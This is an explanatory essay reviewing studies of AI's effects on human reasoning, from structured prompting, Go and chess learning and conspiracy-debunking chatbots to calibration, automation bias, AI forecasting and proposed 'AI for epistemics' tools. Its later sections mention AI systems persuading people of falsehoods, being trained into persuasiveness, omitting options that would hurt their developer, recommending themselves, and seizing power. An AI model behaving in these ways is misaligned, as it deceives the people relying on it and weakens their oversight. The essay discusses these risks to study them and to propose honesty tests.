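In *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), Michael Gerlich tested a procedure for questioning a chatbot. In the study, 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain worked on reasoning tasks, some alone, some using AI however they liked, and some using AI with structured prompts. Experts rated 450 responses. People who used AI without guidance let it do more of the thinking and did not reason any better. With structured prompts, people offloaded less, reported more reflection and got higher ratings.

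The experts rated answers that people had produced *with* AI available, so better prompts may simply have got better material out of the chatbot. People who had to state a claim and ask for objections to it might learn to do so without the chatbot, but Gerlich's ratings don't show that they did.

### What professional Go players learned

Professional players of the board game Go have spent longer than almost anyone learning from AI that is better than they are. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and within about two years players could run very strong programs at home. These programs estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. A player reviewing a lost game might see that one move cut their chance from 55 to 40 per cent, and that the program rated another move highest. But the program doesn't explain why, so the player has to work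 it out by trying different continuations.

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used one of these programs to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after the superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from earlier recorded play more often, and their new moves were better than those made before the programs appeared. Professionals play tournament games without AI, so this is an effect *of* the tool. But they still train with the programs, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain if they stopped.

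The players may partly have memorised good moves. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the programs' arrival and found the greatest improvement early in the game, where memorised sequences help most because later positions rarely repeat. The new moves don't rule out memorisation, since a move copied from a program counts as new if no professional has played it before. Still, memorised moves stop helping once an opponent plays something unexpected, and a player who didn't understand the opening would often lose the advantage. Choi's team also found that players' errors had become fewer and smaller.

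A small chess study came closer to testing understanding. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, along with the program's moves. All four then did better on positions based on the same ideas than they had at the start, and because these positions were new, they can't have memorised the answers. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the task, and at best the result shows near transfer. Neither the Go nor the chess research tested whether players reasoned better about anything else.

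### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested in 2024 whether an AI could change minds with evidence. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

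The effect was just as large two months later, and participants answered the follow-up surveys without the AI. None of the tutoring trials tested people that long after they had used the tool. A professional fact-checker also examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments, largely from the same research group, have reproduced the effect. It was about as strong when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or evidence, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests people were responding to the content of the arguments.

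But a person can respond to evidence without getting better at judging it. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly the same. People also rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. They mostly believed whichever case they heard, although a later conversation could correct a false belief. If conversations with AI had taught them to weigh evidence, they should have been harder to persuade of something false.

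In the 2024 experiments, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly. People may have learned a general lesson, such as to ask how many people would have had to keep a secret. They might equally have come to trust official accounts a little more, which would mislead them whenever an official account was wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether people got better at separating true accusations from false ones.

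### How training in reasoning compares

Long before chatbots, psychologists taught people general rules of reasoning, with lasting effects. Some of the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections and wars. The researchers chose some of them at random to receive less than an hour of training, which included advice such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past.

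Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the others in each of four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. The gain was modest, but it lasted through months of forecasting and applied to events the training had not covered. The forecasters could look up anything they liked, so this was not a test of memory.

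Statistics teaching has had similar effects. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett published experiments on teaching the law of large numbers, the principle that small samples are unreliable guides. One problem described a traveller who often has an excellent first meal at a restaurant but is disappointed when she goes back. People tend to suggest that the chef has changed or that her expectations were too high. A better answer is that one superb meal is a small sample and partly luck. After a short lesson, people gave more answers of this kind, even on topics unlike the examples they had studied. Fong and Nisbett later tested people two weeks after training. Much of the benefit remained, but it was smaller on topics the training had not covered.

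What people study matters as well as how much they study. Darrin Lehman and colleagues followed American graduate students for two years and reported in 1988 that psychology students had improved by about 70 per cent on everyday problems of statistics and method, while chemistry students had not improved. The psychology students had spent those years working with noisy data about people, which resembles the test problems much more than laboratory chemistry does.

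Among the AI trials, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to this kind of training, because many of its courses taught probability, statistics or decision analysis. But students taking an exam know they should use what the course taught them. Fong and colleagues removed that cue by phoning students in a statistics course at home, supposedly for a survey about sport, and asking questions such as why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse the next season. On some of the questions, students called at the end of the term gave statistical explanations more often than those called at the beginning.

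## Judging one's own knowledge and the tool's errors

A student who revises with a chatbot has to judge whether she knows enough to stop and whether the chatbot's answers are right. If she misjudges her own knowledge, she will find out in the exam, without the chatbot, but misjudging an answer can mislead her while she is still using it. Both judgements depend on calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Thamus's second complaint about writing, that readers would seem wiser than they were, was also about calibration.

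### Counting the Internet's knowledge as one's own

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on how searching online affects people's view of their own knowledge. Some participants looked up explanations, such as how a zip works, and others answered the same questions without the Internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher.

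The researchers tested and rejected the ideas that searchers felt more knowledgeable because they had just read more, or because they counted what they could look up as part of what they could explain. Searchers still felt more knowledgeable when the comparison group spent as long on the same material, and even when the search turned up no answer. Searching did not make people more confident about everything. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same effect in four more experiments, comparing searchers with people who read the same explanations without searching.

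Because people were randomly assigned to search or not, the two groups should have had similar knowledge of the unrelated subjects, so their average ratings can't both have been accurate. But the ratings alone don't show which group was wrong. Adrian Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) is more informative because it also included predictions. In eight experiments with 1,917 people, those who had answered general-knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and wrongly expected to know more on a later quiz without the Internet. Ward suggests this happens partly because a search often returns the answer before people have found out whether they could remember it.

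In transactive memory terms, people forget which partner knew the answer, and this can happen with human partners too. *Too humble for words* describes experiments in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher after hearing that experts understood it. In this respect, a search engine may differ from a human expert only in being faster and easier to consult.

### Guessing one's score with AI

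Practising with AI evidently does not automatically lead students to make the same mistake and overrate themselves, even though Wu and colleagues found that scores with AI overpredict scores without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared people's predictions for a six-question final test with their results. On average, all five groups did better than they had predicted. People who had practised with ordinary AI help underestimated their score by 0.53 questions and people without AI by 0.93, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

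A better-known study, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), asked people how well they had done while they still had the AI. It gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so many people would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

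In a second experiment, the researchers promised to pay for accurate guesses and added a group without AI. On average, people with AI solved 13.3 problems and guessed they had solved 17.1, while those without it solved 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems, so the title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is an overstatement.

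Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves much more than the strongest, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, scores were closer together and this gap in overestimation narrowed. In both groups, confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time with AI and 61 per cent without, while guessing would give 50. People who said they understood AI technology well overestimated themselves slightly more.

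### Misjudging how much a tool helps

People can also be wrong about what they gain from a tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

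The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent. Afterwards the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but even the low end is far from what the developers believed.

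The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Others refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

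Since METR can no longer measure the true gain reliably, nobody can say whether developers still overestimate it by as much, though there are some signs that people do. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

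### Calculators that give wrong answers

Accepting a tool's wrong answer can do much more harm than wrongly believing that the tool saves time. In LaCour, Cantú and Davis's *When calculators lie* (2019), American undergraduates did arithmetic with an on-screen calculator that the researchers had rigged to be wrong on certain problems. The errors imitated those caused by mistyping a number or choosing the wrong operation. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or gave the right answer despite the wrong result on the screen.

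In the first experiment, the calculator added 15 per cent to two of the answers. In the second and third, it added 120 per cent and also made two errors of a different kind. The third experiment offered strong performers a chance to win a gift card. For each problem, the table counts only students who used the calculator on it.

| Problem and right answer | Calculator showed | Suspicious students | Suspicious students, with prize |
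|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | about 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 = 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Most students accepted an answer to the division that was more than twice the correct one. A rough check would have exposed the error, because 12 times 1,240 is nearly 15,000. The prize seems to have helped students do better on the mathematics questions, but it did not make them significantly more suspicious.

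Students who scored higher on a test of mathematical understanding were more likely to notice the calculator's errors in all three experiments, although they used it about as much as the others. Familiar situations also helped students notice errors, as long as the error was large. Half of the students saw the subtraction as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942, and an age of 114 is hard to accept. With errors of 15 per cent, the calculator gave a believable age of 60, and the familiar wording made no detectable difference. A four-second delay before the answer appeared didn't help either.

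The students had some reason to ignore these errors, because the calculators they had used for years had almost never been wrong. Even so, the experiment shows that people seldom check an answer unless it seems odd to them, and what seems odd depends on what they already know.

### When the AI is wrong

Researchers have studied the same problem in aircraft cockpits and other automated workplaces since the 1990s. They call it automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when a doctor removes harmless tissue because an AI system marked it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the aid did not point it out, as when a doctor overlooks a growth that the system failed to mark.

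In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested errors of commission with a chatbot, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

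In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI solved 46 per cent of the problems. People with AI solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a step but keep thinking about the problem.

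The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because it includes people who would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure. If it came entirely from the half of the problems on which people consulted the AI, the bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of consultations, which is still a lot. But because the AI gave correct advice about half the time, people with access to it scored about 51 per cent overall, slightly better than people without it.

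With AI, people's confidence rose much more than their accuracy, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers from the AI were not noticeably less confident. In the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, AI raised people's scores and their estimates of their scores by similar amounts. The results may differ because ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in that experiment.

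People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, much as mathematical understanding had helped the calculator users. The second experiment found no clear link between intelligence and following the AI's advice in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who enjoy hard thinking less were easier to persuade. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

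Evidence from ordinary work is self-reported. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had confidence in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it together. The survey measured perceived effort, not skill, and someone who puts less effort into checking a reliable tool may be judging it correctly.

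### How many errors get through

Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half of the time, and few people would keep using such a tool. Let *e* be the share of answers that a tool gets wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that its users catch. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is then

*e*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a firm's AI system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the staff catch 40 per cent of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, the staff catch 20, and 30 get through, or 3 per cent. A new version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but the staff come to trust it and catch only 10 per cent of its errors. Now 20 answers are wrong, the staff catch 2, and 18 get through, or 1.8 per cent. The firm's work is more accurate even though the staff catch a much smaller share of the errors. If they caught none, 20 errors would get through, which is still fewer than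 the 30 under the old version.

The staff know only about the errors they find, which have fallen from 20 to 2 in every 1,000 answers. The system therefore seems ten times as reliable as before, when it is only two and a half times as reliable. This gives them a reason to check even less, and they would be slow to notice if a later update made the system worse.

The fall in *d* is an assumption, but research on visual search makes it plausible. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to luggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading an AI's answers is a different task, but people may also miss a larger share of the errors in them as those errors become rarer.

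Less checking is acceptable when mistakes do little harm, are noticed quickly and can be corrected, as with a summary of a routine meeting. It is dangerous when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose that one of the old system's 50 errors was serious, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, and did 100 times as much harm as each of the other 49. If the staff caught 40 per cent of both kinds, the expected harm was 49 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.6, or about 89 units, where one unit is the harm done by a minor error. Suppose the new version removed only minor errors, leaving 19 of them and the serious one. If the staff now caught 10 per cent of both kinds, the expected harm would be 19 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.9, or about 107 units, even though fewer errors would get through.

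More suspicion does not always help, because users also reject correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the AI rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. Rejecting answers at these rates was worthwhile because half of the answers were wrong. If a tool were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, people who rejected answers at the same rates would reject about 10 of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 and 69 of the 950 right ones, so they would do better to accept everything. They would probably reject fewer answers from a more accurate tool, but checking improves the result only if people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

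### Getting people to check

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. Still, they solved only 46 per cent of the problems on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64 per cent of the problems they did without AI. A prize had not made the calculator users more suspicious, so the feedback may have helped more than the money. Feedback is also harder to provide at work, because someone has to know the right answer.

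Another remedy is to make people think before they see what the AI suggests. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for the person's own decision first, one made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed it only on request. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing each suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to adopt them. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy hard thinking, who probably needed it more.

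Someone who works out every answer before consulting the AI also gives up most of the time it could have saved. A firm could ask staff to answer first on a random tenth of their work, which would keep them in practice and give some idea of the tool's error rate. But if the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 100 checks will turn up two errors on average, and about one time in eight they will turn up none.

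*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a reward for effort and feedback that encouraged people to reflect on their own thinking. The feedback made people rely less on the AI, but neither intervention significantly improved their predictions of their own scores. People can apparently learn to rely less on AI without getting better at judging what they know.

Rare errors may need a different approach. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners see threats more often than real ones occur. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the number of rare targets people missed afterwards. The practice worked mainly by making people readier to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. A firm could similarly plant known errors among an AI system's answers, provided that it removed any the staff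 missed before anyone acted on them.

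## Proposals to use AI to improve public reasoning and governance

Some researchers want to use AI to help with decisions such as a government's judgement of whether a new kind of AI is safe enough to release. They call their programme "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how well a person, group or society forms true beliefs and corrects false ones. In a decision like this, the government can't plant errors among an AI system's answers, as a firm can, because it doesn't already know the right ones.

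### The case for building such tools

Lukas Finnveden made the general case in *Project ideas* (2024) and developed it in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Both were published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Finnveden argues that advanced AI will force people to make hard decisions quickly, and that mistakes could be disastrous. In Finnveden's view, hardly anyone wants AI systems to seize power, so if AI systems ever did, the most likely reason would be that people had underestimated the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that people who recognised the danger could reduce it.

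Finnveden also expects AI to make investigations cheaper and more honest. Software is cheap to copy, so thousands of AI systems could examine a question that one analyst now studies for a week. If work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend) succeeds, people could be surer of an AI's honesty than of a human expert's. Researchers can also control what an AI has seen, which they can't do with a human expert. They could train an AI on texts written before 2015, ask it about 2016, and see which methods of reasoning get the most answers right.

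Finnveden warns against simply waiting for AI good enough to advise people, because the AI that causes the problems might arrive first. Early choices may also persist, because people with poor information can't easily tell which sources would be better, and institutions take years to earn a reputation. People might agree to trust an AI-based method while they don't know which side of a controversy it will favour, then reject it once they do. Finnveden considers these arguments about persistence plausible but less solid than the argument that good judgement matters.

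Finnveden also sees a drawback. Until now, people and groups with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose influence. If AI systems made all the important decisions, people's own judgement could deteriorate without them losing any power.

### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists 19 possible tools. The table covers the main kinds and whether each would need to improve people's unaided reasoning or only the decisions they make with it.

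| Tool | What it would do | Must people reason better without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | No |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence | No, though readers must still judge the evidence |
| Forecasting on request | Turn a vague question into precise ones and estimate probabilities | No |
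| Deep briefing | Set out the options, the people affected and the main uncertainties | No, though users must notice serious errors and omissions |
| Reflection scaffolding | Ask probing questions and push back, like a coach | Only if the aim is lasting personal growth |
| Personalised learning | Build a course around the gaps in a person's knowledge | Yes |
| Facilitation and negotiation | Interview the parties, then propose statements or deals | No, though people must know what they want |

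Most of these tools are meant to help people while they use them (effects *with* a tool), but reliability tracking could also help people who never use it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tracker that would collect a person's public statements, check factual claims against primary sources and predictions against events, and score each kind separately. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. People could try to protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting old posts, so the tracker would also reward interesting claims and record deletions.

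Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what public figures choose to say. Suppose a false claim gains a politician 10 units of support, and being exposed loses them 100. Lying then gains support on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. A tracker that raised that chance from 5 to 20 per cent would make honesty the better choice, even if only journalists consulted it. But if the politician's supporters hardly minded and exposure lost only 5 units, the politician would gain from lying even if exposure were certain.

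Negotiation tools have a different weakness, which is that each party can gain by lying to them. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, each party has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator receives private information from both sides and looks for a deal. Suppose an owner would sell a house for as little as £300,000 and a buyer would pay up to £330,000. The owner may get a better price by telling the mediator that the minimum is £325,000. If the buyer also claims a limit of £305,000, a deal that would have suited both falls through. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can entirely remove the temptation to lie without giving up many good deals.

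### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting offers the best direct test of these ideas, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to predict six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The comparison group had a weaker model told not to make forecasts.

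People with the well-instructed assistant had 24 per cent less error than the comparison group, and people with the biased one had 28 per cent less. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 41 and 29 per cent respectively. This is what one would expect if better advice helped more, but they ran this analysis only after seeing the data.

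The success of the biased assistant is surprising, because when the researchers asked it directly for the refugee figure, its answer was nearly six times too high. Perhaps people ignored its worst advice. Another likely reason is that few people have any idea how many flights are in the air or how much computing power Bitcoin uses, so even a poor assistant could help them get the number of digits right. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers from every group, average errors on some questions differed between groups by up to a factor of a thousand. The researchers did not test participants without the assistant afterwards, so the experiment shows only an effect *with* a tool. That effect probably came more from supplying facts than from improving anyone's reasoning.

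Better individual forecasts can also make a worse crowd. When many people estimate something independently, their errors partly cancel out, but if they all consult the same AI they may share its mistakes. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate. Let *v* be one person's average squared error and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. If errors average zero over many questions, the average squared error of the group's mean forecast is

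*v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

For 100 people with *v* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, the group's error is 10.9. If an AI lowers *v* to 70 but raises *r* to 0.4, each person becomes more accurate, but the group's error rises to 28.4. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this kind of harm and found no consistent evidence of it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the crowd's judgement.

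*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people using AI with the AI alone. It analysed 77 people in Berkeley who forecast events listed on Polymarket, a website where people bet on outcomes. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to every question would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
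|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who used AI scored about 13.6 on average (lower is better), slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Ming writes that the best group matched or beat the market, but its score was slightly worse than the market's. The group still did better than any single model, the best of which scored 4.6. Its members were unusually curious, humble about their own knowledge and good at seeing other people's points of view.

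This was a small pilot, and Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so the scores don't show that reasoning back and forth would help everyone. They also don't refute the advice to think before consulting an AI, because nine people who wanted support for their first guess may have done badly for other reasons.

Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers, which is close to Forethought's idea of reflection scaffolding. Thirty per cent of them reasoned in the most successful way, compared with 21 per cent of people who used ordinary AI. But the people who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Users rated the experience 1 or 2 out of 10.

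### When AI forecasts as well as the professionals

The AI in Schoenegger's experiment was much weaker than the AI of 2026. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of the best AI forecasting bots regularly competes against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on different questions.

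In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. A bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 contest, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. In de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people says they are now close. (He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

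The choice of system matters a great deal. In the summer comparison, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

On questions like those in the tournaments, most officials would probably do better to take a leading system's forecast than to adjust it themselves, so improving their unaided forecasting would add little. But the bots answer questions that someone else has chosen and made precise, and few policy decisions begin with such a question.

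Suppose a minister is considering a safety rule that would cost £1 billion, to prevent an accident that would do £50 billion of harm. The rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than 1/50, or 2 percentage points. An AI forecasts a 6 per cent chance without the rule and 3 per cent with it, so the minister should adopt the rule. But the minister can check only one of those forecasts against what happens, because the rule will either be adopted or not. The £50 billion also depends on how the minister values lives, which isn't a forecast, and the two forecasts don't show whether a different accident might matter more.

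So people still have to choose the question, decide what matters and notice when a question is unlike those on which the system built its track record. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, speculates that people may have a significant role in "sensemaking", or working out what a situation means. The minister could have such a role too. But tournaments don't score this kind of judgement, so there is little evidence that people do it better than AI, or that using AI improves it.

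### Helping groups agree

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion. The AI then drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to choose one. Members criticised the chosen statement, and the AI revised it.

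Participants preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so professional facilitators might have done better. But the AI can mediate for many groups at once. Forethought proposes a faster version for groups of 3 to 300 people, in which an AI interviews everyone privately, maps their disagreements and suggests next steps.

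Agreement is a reasonable aim on a question about values, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose five councillors estimate the cost of a bridge at £40, £50, £60, £90 and £100 million, and the true figure is £95 million. Their estimates are off by £29 million on average. After a discussion, they all settle on the middle estimate of £60 million. They now agree, but each is off by £35 million. A mediator that looks for the statement most members will accept could easily produce this result.

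The Habermas Machine experiments measured preference, perceived quality and agreement, so they don't show whether groups became better at judging facts. To test that, researchers could give groups factual questions with checkable answers and compare AI mediation with a human facilitator and with a simple average of private estimates. Forethought similarly suggests testing facilitation tools in games with clear ways to win and fail. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) presents a roadmap by Google's Jigsaw unit and 22 facilitators for tools that could support group discussions.

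### Who would use the tools, and who would control them

Officials might ignore even an excellent tool. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on forecasting and other tools for strategic awareness points out that someone inside an organisation has to risk their own reputation and budget to adopt one. Reflective assistants face a harder problem because, as Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on tools for personal decisions warns, the people who would gain most may have fixed beliefs and little wish to examine them. The low ratings for Ming's questioning model suggest that even willing users may not enjoy being questioned.

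Forethought replies that most people needn't use the tools directly. Weather satellites improve everyone's forecasts, though hardly anyone looks at the satellite data. This argument holds for forecasting and tracing sources, because a newspaper or search engine can pass on the results, but not for a coaching tool meant to make a particular minister think again, who has to use it directly.

A more serious objection is that the same methods can persuade people of falsehoods. Conversations with AI have lowered belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but in later experiments AI raised it about as effectively. Finnveden hopes for "asymmetric persuasion", in which AI is much better at convincing people of true things than false ones. He cites a safety test in which models showed this advantage, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that it is not reliable.

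Finnveden suggests testing an AI's honesty by measuring whether people who have discussed a topic with it then answer related questions better or worse on their own. This could catch a system that misleads people without stating anything false. Forethought also proposes swapping the company or political party in otherwise identical questions to see whether an AI's answer changes.

Such tests are hardest to design for philosophy and long-term strategy, where nobody has a reliable set of correct answers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that if developers reward an AI for explanations that people find helpful, they may train it to be persuasive. People could then think they understood a confusing question when they had only heard a satisfying answer.

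Reliance on such systems could also concentrate power. Whoever had the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre opponents or make money, then spend that money on better forecasts. A mediocre tool that became popular early might stay popular by recommending itself. Negotiation tools that keep information secret could help companies fix prices, or even a small group plan a coup.

Finnveden and others at Forethought want governments, companies and opposition parties to get access to the tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect them. Independent groups that can't afford to build a powerful system could still evaluate other people's. This should work well for forecasts, which anyone can score after the event, but it will be much harder for briefings. If a system advising a government leaves out an option that would hurt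 its developer, there may be no false statement for an auditor to find.

An official who knew the subject might notice the missing option, so governments still need some people who can analyse a problem without the tool. Forethought lists the loss of critical reasoning through reliance on AI among its lesser concerns, but it would make all the others worse.

### Whether better judgement needs more capable AI

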